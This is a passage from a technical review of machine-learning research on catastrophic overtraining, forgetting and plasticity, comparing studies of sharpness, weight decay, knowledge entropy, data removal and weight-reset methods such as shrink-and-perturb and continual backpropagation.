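Without noise, the loss falls at every step, but with noise it is lowest after two features. Learning the third feature raises it, because a feature of strength 0.8 reduces the loss without noise by only 0.64 and adds 0.80 of damage from the noise. If the noise variance were half as large, 2dγ² would be 0.5, so the third feature would be worth learning and only the fourth would do harm. This agrees with the later turning points that Springer and colleagues saw with less noise.

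They then replace the noise with fine-tuning on a task that uses the same features at different strengths. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its strength in the new task. A feature that the network didn't learn in pre-training stays at zero, because the gradient is zero when both layers are at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 0.4 in pre-training and 1 in the new task. If the network never learned it, the pre-training loss after fine-tuning includes 0.4² = 0.16. If the network learned it, fine-tuning moves it from 0.4 to 1, and the loss includes 0.6² = 0.36. In general, having learned a feature makes the pre-training loss after fine-tuning higher when the feature is more than twice as strong in the new task as in the old one.

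A penalty λ on moving away from the pre-trained weights raises this threshold from 2 times to 2 + λ times, so the damage starts later. The penalty also keeps each feature from reaching the strength that the target task needs.

Without a penalty, more pre-training always improves the target task in this model, because a learned feature adds nothing to the target loss after fine-tuning, whereas a feature stuck at zero adds the square of its target strength, which is 1 in the example. The model can explain why long pre-training leads to more forgetting, and it fits the result with images, but it cannot explain why OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions.

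### Why overtraining does not show that forgetting helps

The evidence on overtraining mostly doesn't support the claim that pre-trained knowledge gets in the way of fine-tuning, though the two ideas are sometimes similar. The OLMo-1B model pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens forgot more during instruction tuning than the one pre-trained on 2.3 trillion, and it also followed instructions less well. If forgetting had helped, the model that forgot more should have followed instructions better. The drops in scores on ARC, PIQA and HellaSwag are themselves forgetting, since instruction tuning does not teach the skills these benchmarks test.

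The results also compare longer pre-training with shorter pre-training rather than with random weights, so they are not a case of negative transfer from pre-training as a whole. They fit best with the idea that long training leaves weights in a state that later training easily damages. Changing the length of pre-training cannot show whether any particular knowledge is harmful, because a longer run also affects capacity and the state of the weights.

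### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trace the sensitivity to the falling learning rate at the end of pre-training. Their argument uses sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises when the weights move. For a single weight w with loss hw²/2, where h is the sharpness, a gradient step at learning rate η multiplies w by (1 − ηh). If ηh is more than 2, the weight overshoots the minimum by more at each step and training becomes unstable, so the learning rate limits the sharpness to about 2/η. Ordinary training tends to increase the sharpness until it reaches this limit. Lowering the learning rate raises the limit, so the model can become sharper.

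Language models train with more complicated algorithms than this, so Rofin and colleagues checked the prediction on published checkpoints of five models. Exact sharpness takes too much computation at that size, so they estimated it by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the models' predictions changed. Two of the models, SmolLM3 (3 billion weights) and Apertus (8 billion), were trained at a learning rate that stayed constant for most of pre-training and fell only at the end. Their estimated sharpness stayed flat while the rate was constant and rose steeply when it began to fall. When Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned successive SmolLM3 checkpoints, forgetting jumped at the same point.

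Their estimate of sharpness is almost the same quantity as the sensitivity to noise in the controlled runs, so finding that sensitive models are sharp adds little. The timing is the useful new evidence, because SmolLM3 kept processing tokens throughout the flat phase without becoming more sensitive, which we would not expect if sensitivity depended only on token count. This evidence is still a correlation, as Rofin and colleagues acknowledge, since nobody re-ran SmolLM3 with a different schedule.

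They also asked whether a model has to forget to learn. They fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on Anthropic-HH at a range of learning rates, and compared them at equal loss on the fine-tuning data. Models that reached a given loss with a higher rate did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal representations had moved further from the original model's.

Rofin and colleagues explain this by looking at single steps. The representations drift in proportion to the step size, while the fall in loss grows more slowly because a big step partly overshoots. Suppose, for illustration, that a step of size a lowers the loss by a − a²/2. A step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.375 and a step of 1 by 0.5. The larger step causes twice the drift for only a third more progress, so the drift per unit of progress is 2 instead of 1.33. Higher sharpness has the same effect. If the sharpness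 doubles, the reduction becomes a − a², and even a step of 0.5 causes a drift of 2 per unit of progress.

In this comparison, Rofin and colleagues matched the models on their loss over the training conversations, not over unseen ones. A model with a higher rate might therefore have learned something more general that the training loss does not capture. Their advice to use the lowest rate that does not harm the fine-tuning task allows for this possibility.

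*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* measures fine-tuning loss on held-out data and deliberately changes sharpness instead of only observing it. It covers more than 80 pre-training runs with models of 20 to 150 million weights. Some runs used sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours regions where the loss stays low all around.

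Models with 60 million weights were pre-trained on 192 billion tokens and then fine-tuned on code. Fine-tuning raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after normal pre-training but by only 0.1 after pre-training with SAM, at the same fine-tuning loss. Most of the forgetting in the normally trained model was therefore not needed to learn the new task. SAM's advantage held when the models had equal loss before fine-tuning, so it does not come from SAM training more slowly. The advantage also grew with the number of pre-training tokens.

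Simpler changes had similar effects. Higher peak learning rates in pre-training reduced forgetting, even when they were too high for the best pre-training loss. So did a shorter period of decay at the end: lowering the rate over the last 5% of training gave the least forgetting of any setting in the experiment, while 20% gave the lowest pre-training loss. Forgetting is approximately

½ × (distance that fine-tuning moves the weights)² × sharpness in the direction of the move

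and the measurements attribute the gain from SAM to the lower sharpness, not to a shorter distance. The formula holds only roughly. For models with long pre-training it overestimates the damage.

At larger scale, an OLMo-2 model with a billion weights, already pre-trained on 4 trillion tokens, was trained on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual recipe. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks (42.9 against 43.2). After both versions were fine-tuned to the same loss, the SAM version had forgotten 31% less with one mathematics dataset, 22% less with another and 35% less with instruction data, but no less with a music dataset.

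### Does decay explain the controlled runs?

The controlled runs seem hard to explain by learning-rate decay. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run, whether it had 4 billion tokens or 128 billion, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. If only the final learning rate mattered, all of the models should have been equally sharp. The sharpness limit of 2/η also grows without bound as the rate η goes to zero, so it cannot determine a model's final sharpness.

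The decay explanation can still hold if the time a model spends at low learning rates matters. A cosine schedule stretches with the length of the run, so the rate is below a tenth of its peak for about the last fifth of training, which is 0.8 billion tokens in the shortest run and 26 billion in the longest. Sharpness needs many steps to grow after the limit on it rises, so a longer run gives it more time. This fits the benefit of shorter decay periods. It also fits the sharpness-aware experiments, where models with cosine schedules became steadily sharper in the direction of fine-tuning as they were trained on more tokens.

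None of these experiments separates the effect of the number of tokens from that of the length of the low-rate phase. A clean test would fix the number of tokens in that phase and vary only the constant phase before it. If forgetting stayed the same, decay would be the main cause. The flat phase in SmolLM3 and Apertus suggests that forgetting might stay the same, at least over the range of lengths in those runs. However, the linear model of overtraining has no learning-rate schedule, since it assumes infinitely small steps, and it still becomes more sensitive as it learns weaker features. Decay probably explains much of the effect in real language models, but Rofin and colleagues go further than their data when they state in a section title that sharpening causes overtraining.

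### Weight decay in pre-training

More weight decay in pre-training might help later learning, because it slowly erases whatever the data do not keep reinforcing. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pre-trained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay. They then fine-tuned the models on six tasks with step-by-step reasoning, five on language and common sense, and one on safety.

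At each step, weight decay multiplies a weight by 1 minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. The learning rate in the OLMo-2 runs peaked at 0.0004. At that rate, a weight that the data no longer affect would take about 17,000 steps to halve under the usual decay setting of 0.1, but the shorter runs lasted only about 14,000 steps. At a setting of 1.0, the weight would halve in about 1,700 steps. The usual setting therefore erases little in the shorter runs, while the higher one erases a great deal.

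The best setting for the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning was usually higher than the best setting for the pre-trained model itself. With 20 tokens per weight, the best value after fine-tuning was 1.0 for every model, compared with 0.5 to 1.0 before fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per weight, tested only on OLMo-2, it was 0.3 after fine-tuning and 0.1 before.

The conflict between low pre-training loss and good performance after fine-tuning is clearest in the long runs. The pre-training loss on held-out text was 2.609 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.621 with 0.3 and 2.706 with 1.0. After fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better than the one trained with 0.1. The pre-training runs differed only in weight decay, so it caused the improvement. However, the long runs covered only four settings, and even 140 tokens per weight is far below the roughly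 3,000 of OLMo-1B. Han and colleagues note that in very long runs, a much lower pre-training loss may outweigh the benefit.

The effect on stability was mixed. Han and colleagues measured accuracy on five general benchmarks before and after fine-tuning on the reasoning tasks. Models that learned the new tasks better also tended to have higher accuracy on the general benchmarks afterwards, although some of them had started higher and lost more.

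Higher weight decay may have improved fine-tuning by making the model forget details of individual training examples. Han and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap between the loss on training text and on new text, which suggests that the model retained fewer of those details. But higher decay also made useful information easier to extract. In nearly every comparison, a simple linear classifier could identify the sentiment or topic of a text more accurately from the internal representations of these models. Higher decay also halved the effective rank of one set of matrices in the attention layers, meaning that they used about half as many independent directions. The better fine-tuning could come from any of these changes, and Han and colleagues describe their evidence on mechanisms as correlational. The erasing happened during pre-training, while new text kept restoring what was useful,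 so it was gentler than removing knowledge from a finished model.

### Knowledge entropy

Long pre-training may also make models harder to teach because they come to use a smaller part of the network. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, studied the feed-forward layers of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion weights. Each layer multiplies its input by one matrix to get a list of coefficients, then uses them to mix the rows of a second matrix. Earlier work treats those rows as memory vectors that store facts.

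Kim and colleagues averaged the size of each coefficient over a large amount of text and scaled the averages to add up to 1. The entropy of a layer is −Σ p ln p, where each p is one of these scaled averages, and knowledge entropy is the sum over all layers. If a layer uses four memory vectors equally, its entropy is 1.39. If one vector has 97% of the total and the others have 1% each, it is 0.17. Knowledge entropy fell throughout pre-training in both models, so later checkpoints relied on fewer memory vectors.

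The researchers continued training from various checkpoints on abstracts of biomedical papers, mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented people and events that were each shown ten times. They then tested how well the model predicted facts from the invented paragraphs and how much its scores had dropped on six general benchmarks. Later checkpoints learned less of the new material and forgot more of the old. After the extra training, a checkpoint from about halfway through pre-training tended to have the best results on both the invented facts and the benchmarks.

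Both measures declined together, whereas stability and plasticity usually trade off. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning at 0.94 and with forgetting at −0.96. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because anything that changes steadily during pre-training would correlate strongly with both. The learning rate of the OLMo runs also fell over the same period, so greater sharpness could explain at least the forgetting.

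Kim and colleagues therefore tested the explanation directly. In the final checkpoint, they took the half of the memory vectors with the lowest average coefficients and made them more active by scaling up the weights that produce those coefficients, so that further training would spread its updates over more of the network. With enough scaling, the model learned more and forgot less than the unmodified one. When they made the same vectors even less active, learning and retention both got worse. This is stronger evidence than the correlations. However, the modified model remained worse than a mid-training checkpoint with similar entropy, and the same treatment tended to harm early and mid-stage checkpoints, so something besides inactive memory vectors must contribute to the decline.

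Scaling up inactive vectors adds no knowledge and removes none deliberately, so the result supports the claim that long training leaves weights hard to train further, but not the claim that old knowledge misleads the model. It also seems to conflict with the finding of no overtraining at 7 billion weights, since the later 7-billion checkpoints did worse here as well. The difference may come from the learning rate, because Kim and colleagues mainly used one fairly high rate for all checkpoints, while Springer and colleagues chose the best rate for each.

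### Vision models that stop pre-training early

An earlier study of image classifiers also found overtraining, but the result depended on how the model was reused. In *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) saved checkpoints of two networks while pre-training them on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and transferred them to nine other datasets. When they froze the network and trained only a new last layer, checkpoints from the middle of pre-training did best. When they fine-tuned the whole network, longer pre-training generally gave better results, although the last checkpoint was not always the best.

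In a smaller experiment, Deng and colleagues pre-trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and transferred it to handwritten digits. When the pre-trained layers were frozen, longer pre-training lowered accuracy on the digits, from 96.5% after 5 passes through the data to 88.5% after 200. After full fine-tuning, the two checkpoints were nearly equal, at 99.3% and 99.5%.

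The researchers split each network's features into a main part, which contains the directions with the largest values, and a residual part with the rest. As pre-training increased from 5 to 200 passes, accuracy at recognising digits fell from 88% to 59% using the main part and rose from 55% to 71% using the residual part. They think long pre-training fits the main part to the source classes, which hurts if the layers are frozen. Fine-tuning easily repairs the main part, and the richer residual part then gives the longer-trained network a small advantage.

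Pre-training left something unhelpful in these networks, but ordinary fine-tuning removed it. This agrees with the theory, where retraining the last layer and fine-tuning the whole network have different errors and different conditions for negative transfer. The pattern also depends on the labels, since frozen features kept improving with longer pre-training under MoCo-v2, which pre-trains on images without labels.

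### Removing harmful source data

A more direct way to test whether some knowledge is harmful is to leave it out of pre-training and see whether the target task improves. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, did this with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They first needed to know which classes hurt. Dropping a single class has almost no effect, since ImageNet has, for example, more than 100 breeds of dog, so they dropped many at once. They pre-trained 7,540 networks, each on a random half of the classes, and transferred every one to each target task. For a source class C and a target image t, they computed

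influence of C on t = average score on t with C in pre-training − average score on t without C

where the score is the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. A negative influence means that networks did worse on the image when their pre-training included the class.

The helpful classes were mostly the ones you would expect. For CIFAR-10, which includes frogs and horses, the ImageNet classes "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse" had some of the largest positive influences. "Bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle" were among the harmful classes. Jain and colleagues then pre-trained new networks without the most harmful classes. The table gives accuracy on some of their 11 target tasks. Its last column is for networks trained only on classes related in meaning to the target.

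| Target task (accuracy, %) | All of ImageNet | Without harmful classes | Related classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.4 | 87.6 | 87.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.2 | 83.6 | 75.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.4 | 61.5 | 55.2 |
| Cars | 39.6 | 40.6 | 21.7 |
| Food | 56.2 | 56.9 | 39.4 |
| Flowers | 82.9 | 82.9 | – |

Five of the 11 tasks gained more than one point, and the others gained less or nothing. These gains are slightly overstated, because each is the best result from trying several numbers of removed classes. The last column shows how much seemingly irrelevant knowledge contributes. A network trained only on car-related classes was far worse at telling cars apart than one trained on all of ImageNet. Pets were the only task where training on the related classes alone beat training on all of ImageNet.

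This experiment tests the premise of selective forgetting better than changes in length do, because it changes what the network learns and keeps the training recipe the same. As a control, Jain and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 results with those of networks pre-trained without the same number of randomly chosen classes. Removing random classes frees as much capacity as removing harmful ones, so if only removing the harmful ones helps, the content must matter. They also removed the classes that were harmful for CIFAR-10 before transfer to other datasets. This worked better than removing random classes but not as well as using the influences calculated for each dataset, so what counts as harmful knowledge depends largely on the target task. The influences did carry over well from ResNet-18, the network they used, to the larger ResNet-50.

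The source of the harm was sometimes visible in single images. The transferred network often mistook one CIFAR-10 photograph of a dog for a horse, and the class "sorrel horse" had a strongly negative influence on its predictions for that photograph. After Jain and colleagues removed the class, the network classified the dog correctly more often. They repeated this for 14 classes, using the eight images that each class influenced most. Without the class, the network classified 53% of these 112 images correctly more often and 34% less often. So the average harm a class does to an image poorly predicts the effect of removing that class alone. A class can also harm one image but help the task overall, as "sorrel horse" did.

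A network pre-trained without a class develops different features from the start, while a method that removes the class afterwards has to work with features shared among many classes. The gains in the table are therefore evidence that some knowledge is harmful, but not that a later procedure could remove it cleanly. The gains also come from retraining only the last layer. The experiments by Deng and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning can repair features that do badly when frozen, so the same classes might do less harm if the whole network were fine-tuned.

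The computation required is a further obstacle. In the version published in 2023, Jain and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes just under 20 days on eight graphics processors, although training 1,000 networks instead of 7,540 would still give meaningful influences. *Selectivity Drives Productivity* (2023) describes the method as effective but prohibitively slow, since choosing the data takes far more computing than the transfer itself. Thousands of pre-training runs are infeasible for a large language model.

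The harm from unsuitable source data should also shrink as the target dataset grows, as it does in the linear models. *The Role of Pre-Training Data in Transfer Learning* (Entezari, 2023) compared seven pre-training datasets on nine target tasks and found this pattern, with the choice of pre-training data mattering most when there were only a few target examples and less as their number grew. Removing harmful knowledge is therefore most likely to be worthwhile when target examples are scarce, which is also when it is hardest to tell which knowledge is harmful.

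## Experiments that reset or shrink weights

Many researchers alter the weights of a trained network and then continue training, instead of changing pre-training. The methods in this section choose weights by position, size or use, or alter all of them equally, without regard to the knowledge the weights hold. A gain from these methods can show that earlier training left the weights hard to train further, but not that a particular piece of knowledge was harmful.

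### Warm starts and shrink-and-perturb

Companies often update a model as new data come in. The method that takes the least computation is a warm start, which means continuing training from the current weights. Ash and Adams (2019) tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on a random half of the photographs until it converged, then continued training it on all of them. For comparison, they trained a second network on all the photographs from random weights.

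Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started one did worse on new images. With the Adam training algorithm, its accuracy was 74.4%, against 78.0% for the fresh network. With plain gradient descent, it was 51.7% against 56.2%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the accuracies with Adam were 35.0% and 41.4%. Even a few passes through the first half of the data lowered accuracy somewhat, and the gap grew when the first portion of data was smaller.

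Misleading knowledge cannot explain this, since the two halves come from the same collection and the first half stays in the training data. Lack of capacity is also unlikely, because both networks fitted every image. The remaining explanation is the state of the weights. Logistic regression, which has a single layer, lost less than one point from a warm start on every dataset, so the problem seems specific to deeper networks.

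Ash and Adams tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks caught up with fresh ones, but they took about as long to train. Their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so they had apparently forgotten most of the first stage. This doesn't show that forgetting helped them catch up, since a high learning rate moves the weights far from the start and can also improve accuracy for other reasons.

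The remedy that Ash and Adams propose is called shrink-and-perturb. Before each new round of training, every weight changes as follows:

new weight = λ × old weight + small random noise

Like the factor c in the linear-model example, λ ranges from 0, which is a fresh start, to 1, which keeps everything. Ash and Adams fed a ResNet 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images at a time and applied the rule before each round. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch every round and trained much faster. Smaller values of λ gave higher accuracy than retraining and still saved time.

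Shrinking a network's weights can preserve its knowledge while lowering its confidence. Suppose a network has L layers of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and no added constants or normalisation. Multiplying every weight by a factor λ between 0 and 1 multiplies the final outputs by λ^L, which lowers the confidence but keeps the ranking of the classes. For example, if a three-layer network favours one of two classes by a margin of 5, it gives that class a probability of 99.3%. With λ = 0.6, the margin falls to 0.216 × 5 = 1.08 and the probability to about 75%. If that class is correct, the error that drives learning, 1 minus this probability, rises from 0.007 to 0.25.

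Shrinking the weights helps because a warm-started network gets almost no gradient from images it already fits and a large one from new images. Ash and Adams measured this imbalance and found that shrink-and-perturb largely removed it. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking, which, unlike shrinking, damages the learned predictions, made training much slower and did not fully close the gap, so forgetting more was not better.

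They also tested transfer between different datasets. Pre-training often helped when target images were scarce, but training from scratch frequently did better once there were enough of them. For some dissimilar pairs of datasets, training from scratch did better regardless of the number of target images. Shrink-and-perturb with λ = 0.3 did at least as well as the better of pre-training and training from scratch. In the linear models, pre-training stops mattering once target data are plentiful, but here it became harmful, so leftover values in directions the data do not cover cannot be the whole explanation.

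### Do the gains survive good regularization?

Ash and Adams trained without a learning-rate schedule or data augmentation, which shows the network randomly flipped or cropped copies of the images. Most practical image classifiers use both. They did test three forms of regularization (techniques that reduce overfitting), including penalties on large weights, and the gap remained.

Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (*When Does Re-initialization Work?*, 2022) trained more than 15,000 models to test whether the gains survive stronger regularization. They split each run into stages, using the same data throughout and the same total number of steps as ordinary training. Between stages, they set each weight to 0.4 times its old value plus 0.1 times a fresh random value. In the table, "full" regularization means carefully tuned data augmentation, weight decay and a falling learning rate.

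| Test accuracy (%) | Ordinary training | Shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no regularization | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10, full | 95.0 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-100, no regularization | 55.5 | 63.1 |
| CIFAR-100, full | 77.9 | 77.5 |
| ImageNet, no augmentation | 59.1 | 63.7 |
| ImageNet, full | 70.8 | 69.7 |

The gains of about 5 to 8 points disappeared under full regularization. Zaidi and colleagues suspect that shrinking partly duplicates weight decay, since both keep the weights small. Shrinking still protected against poor choices of learning rate and weight decay. On CIFAR-100 with augmentation and a falling learning rate, ordinary training dropped to 67.6% accuracy at one low learning rate without weight decay, while shrink-and-perturb stayed above 73% at every combination.

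They also repeated the warm-start experiment, with CIFAR-100 arriving in five portions. Without regularization, they found the same gap as Ash and Adams. With full regularization, warm starts, fresh starts and shrink-and-perturb all performed about the same, and there was no warm-start gap on ImageNet either. Much of the original problem came from weak regularization, so a reset method that beats poorly regularized fine-tuning may only be compensating for that weakness.

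Training on wrong labels was an exception. Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 40% of the training images in Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. They combined shrink-and-perturb with distillation, in which each stage also learns to imitate the network from the previous stage. This beat ordinary training by more than 15 points, even with full regularization, and changing the length of ordinary training did not close the gap. Networks tend to fit correctly labelled images early and memorise wrong labels later, so the researchers suspect that each reset interrupts the memorising.

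### The forget-and-relearn hypothesis

Zhou, Vani and colleagues (2022), in *Fortuitous Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, build a general account, called forget-and-relearn, on the idea that resets remove some things before others. Training alternates between a step that damages the network and a period of retraining. They hypothesize that retraining strengthens the features that remain useful each time the conditions change, so a forgetting step that spares good features steers the network towards them.

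A forgetting step must meet two conditions:

- It lowers accuracy on the training data, so that there is something to relearn.
- It leaves some information from the earlier network, which in practice means that accuracy stays above chance.

A full reset fails the second condition. A change so mild that the network still classifies every training image correctly fails the first.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits after giving some of the images random labels. At each training step they copied the network and damaged the copy's weights, for instance by resetting a random subset. The copies lost much more accuracy on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones, even when the original network classified both groups perfectly. In a separate test, the damage affected difficult images more than easy ones. Damage that ignores what the weights encode can still be selective,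 because memorised exceptions are more fragile than general patterns.

In one experiment, Zhou and colleagues repeatedly reset the later layers of a ResNet-18 and kept the early ones, because earlier research had found that a network's predictions for difficult examples settle in its later layers. They trained it on five small datasets for ten rounds. The baseline had no resets but trained for the same total time, and every network in the table used label smoothing, a regularizer. The random-subset row shows an older method that resets the same randomly chosen part of the network in every round.

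| Test accuracy (%) | Flowers | Birds | Aircraft | Indoor scenes | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resets, equal training time | 66.9 | 70.5 | 65.3 | 61.3 | 66.2 |
| Reset a random subset | 63.3 | 66.5 | 63.3 | 59.6 | 63.9 |
| Reset later layers | 70.9 | 72.5 | 70.8 | 64.4 | 68.5 |

Resetting a random subset did worse than training for longer. Training accuracy stayed near 100% after most of those resets, so the method did not meet the first condition. As a control, Zhou and colleagues reset the early layers and kept the later ones, which did worse than resetting the later layers or not resetting at all. But the control reset only 6% or 25% of the weights, against 75% in the main method, so the two differed in how much they reset as well as where. Resetting later layers also helped on Tiny ImageNet, but not significantly on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

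These networks started from random weights and trained only on the target task. They forgot target examples they had memorised, then relearned from the same data. Pre-trained knowledge may behave differently. For example, if a model reads contracts, a word's everyday sense has appeared millions of times in its pre-training data, and a reset won't necessarily remove that sense before it removes something useful.

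Zhou and colleagues also count RIFLE, a 2020 method, as an example of forget-and-relearn. It improves transfer by repeatedly resetting the final layer during fine-tuning, which produces larger changes in the layers below. A classifier fine-tuned on new classes normally gets a new final layer, so RIFLE mostly erases what the model has just learned about the target task.

### Loss of plasticity over many tasks

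Regularization closed the warm-start gap when the data arrived in five portions, but it may not be enough over longer sequences. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart two ImageNet classes, such as cats and houses, and networks were tested on new images from those classes. Task difficulty does not change over time, so falling accuracy means that the network is learning less well. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they did little better than a linear classifier, and sometimes worse, at every learning rate shown.

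A second experiment added weight decay, data augmentation and a learning-rate schedule, standard techniques that the first had left out. An 18-layer network learned CIFAR-100 five classes at a time. The old classes stayed in the training data, so catastrophic forgetting was not a factor. The continuing network did better at first than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower. Zaidi and colleagues found no such gap under similar regularization, but they trained their network in five stages instead of 20, and each stage added a random sample of the data instead of new classes.

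Dohare and colleagues link the loss to three changes inside the network:

- **Inactive units.** A ReLU unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. If that happens for every training example, the gradient through the unit is zero and its incoming weights stop learning.
- **Growing weights.** Weights grew steadily during ordinary training, and large weights slow further learning.
- **Falling feature rank.** The rank measures how many independent directions the units' outputs span. If 512 units all respond in nearly the same way, a new task has little more than one feature to work with.

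Methods that prevented these changes mostly preserved plasticity, although no experiment isolated a single cause. A penalty on large weights and shrink-and-perturb both maintained performance over thousands of two-class tasks. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, shrink-and-perturb reduced the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it. Small weights can also cause problems. When the researchers trained a simulated ant to walk, a weight penalty prevented the collapse seen with the standard algorithm but kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit to a good way of walking.

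The best results came from continual backpropagation, which resets a few units at a time. It keeps a running score for each unit, equal to the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights. At long intervals, it gives the unit with the lowest score new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit doesn't affect the network's output until training changes those weights. Units that have just been reset are exempt from further resets for a while so that they have time to become useful. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method reset about one of the 512 units in the last hidden layer every 200 updates and eliminated the loss of plasticity.

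Continual backpropagation is designed to preserve as much existing knowledge as possible, and it outperformed shrink-and-perturb, which changes every weight. This result supports the claim that long training leaves weights in a poor state, and it suggests that recovery does not require losing useful knowledge.

It is less clear how much this matters for fine-tuning. Dohare and colleagues note that plasticity loss may not appear when there are only a few tasks, and fine-tuning usually adds just one. In another experiment on digits, plasticity loss was milder in wider networks but did not vanish. They considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive.

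### Resets in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, so its behaviour determines what data it collects. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of training updates per environment step.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experience in a way that damages later learning. To produce an extreme case, they let a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 data points and updated its network 100,000 times on them. They then resumed normal training, but the robot had still not recovered almost a million steps later.

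Another experiment tested whether such an agent fails because it collects poor data. The researchers trained an agent at a replay ratio of 9, at which it performed badly, then gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent learned quickly, which showed that the data were good enough but the old network could not learn from them.

The proposed remedy is to reset part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues reset the whole network for SAC, the last three of seven layers for DrQ, and only the final layer for SPR. They tested SAC and DrQ on control tasks and SPR on Atari games. With resets, SPR's average score rose from 0.38 to 0.48, where 1 is human performance, and DrQ's rose from 569 to 762. These averages exclude the best and worst quarters of the runs, as do the averages in the table for SAC on ten control tasks.

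| Replay ratio | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets hurt at the lowest ratio, but the more the agent trained on the same data, the more they helped. With each version at its own best settings, SAC scored 656 with resets and 501 without. Ordinary regularization did not produce the same gain. A penalty on large weights lowered the best SAC score from 501 to 412, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, lowered it to 219. So the finding that good regularization makes resets unnecessary holds for image classification but not for these agents.

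The agents recovered within a few thousand steps on some tasks because the buffer still held all their past experience. When the researchers also emptied the buffer at each reset, the agents had to learn almost from scratch. Resetting the whole network noticeably lowered the score of the Atari agent, whose early layers contain more that is slow to learn.

Heavy priming also differs greatly from pre-training. The robot's network overfitted 100 data points, whereas a language model trains on billions or trillions of tokens, so the experiment is better evidence about repeated training on a small early dataset than about broad pre-training.

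### Resetting token embeddings during pre-training

A language model first converts each input token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the rest of the network, called the body, then processes. To adapt an English model to another language, developers can keep the body and learn new embeddings. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, found that this works with ample text in the new language, but that accuracy drops sharply with fewer than about 10 million tokens.

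They therefore trained the model to recover from losing its embeddings. During pre-training on English, they reset all the embeddings to random values every 1,000 updates, or about 125 times in a run of 125,000. Each time, they also restarted the embeddings' learning-rate schedule and the training algorithm's running averages for them. The body, taken from the 12-layer RoBERTa-base model, was never reset. The loss jumped after each reset, then recovered as the model relearned its English embeddings.

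To adapt a model to a new language, Chen and colleagues froze its body and trained new embeddings on 5 million tokens of unlabelled text in that language. Separately, they froze the English embeddings and trained the body on an English task. They then combined the new embeddings with the adapted body and tested the model in the new language, without training it on any labelled examples in that language. In XNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing gives about 33% accuracy. MLQA and XQuAD are question-answering tests, scored by overlap with the correct answer.

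| Test | Standard pre-training | With embedding resets |
|---|---|---|
| XNLI, average of 14 languages | 53.3 | 62.7 |
| XNLI, Thai | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| XNLI, Vietnamese | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| XNLI, English | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| MLQA, average | 34.3 | 43.4 |
| XQuAD, average | 36.1 | 49.0 |

The gains were largest for languages distant from English, such as Thai, Arabic and Turkish. Of the 14 new languages, only Vietnamese scored lower on XNLI with resets. Earlier studies that adapted standard models with all the available text had averaged about 66% on XNLI, so the resets recovered most of the accuracy lost to the lack of data. The model with resets also adapted faster. After 5,000 updates, about 4% of the full adaptation, it averaged 57.8% on XNLI, compared with 37.2% for the standard model.

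Both models discard their English embeddings when they move to a new language, so the comparison tests whether repeated resets during pre-training help the body work with new embeddings, not whether losing the English ones helps. Chen and colleagues suggest that a body trained with embeddings that are never reset comes to rely on shortcuts tied to them, while one whose embeddings are repeatedly reset learns more general processing. The shortcuts would then be a kind of harmful knowledge, but the evidence is indirect because they inferred this from the scores. The one-point loss in English also depended on the supply of English text after each reset. Someone who downloads a finished model would have to pre-train it again to add these resets.

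### Finding the nearest weights that are easy to train

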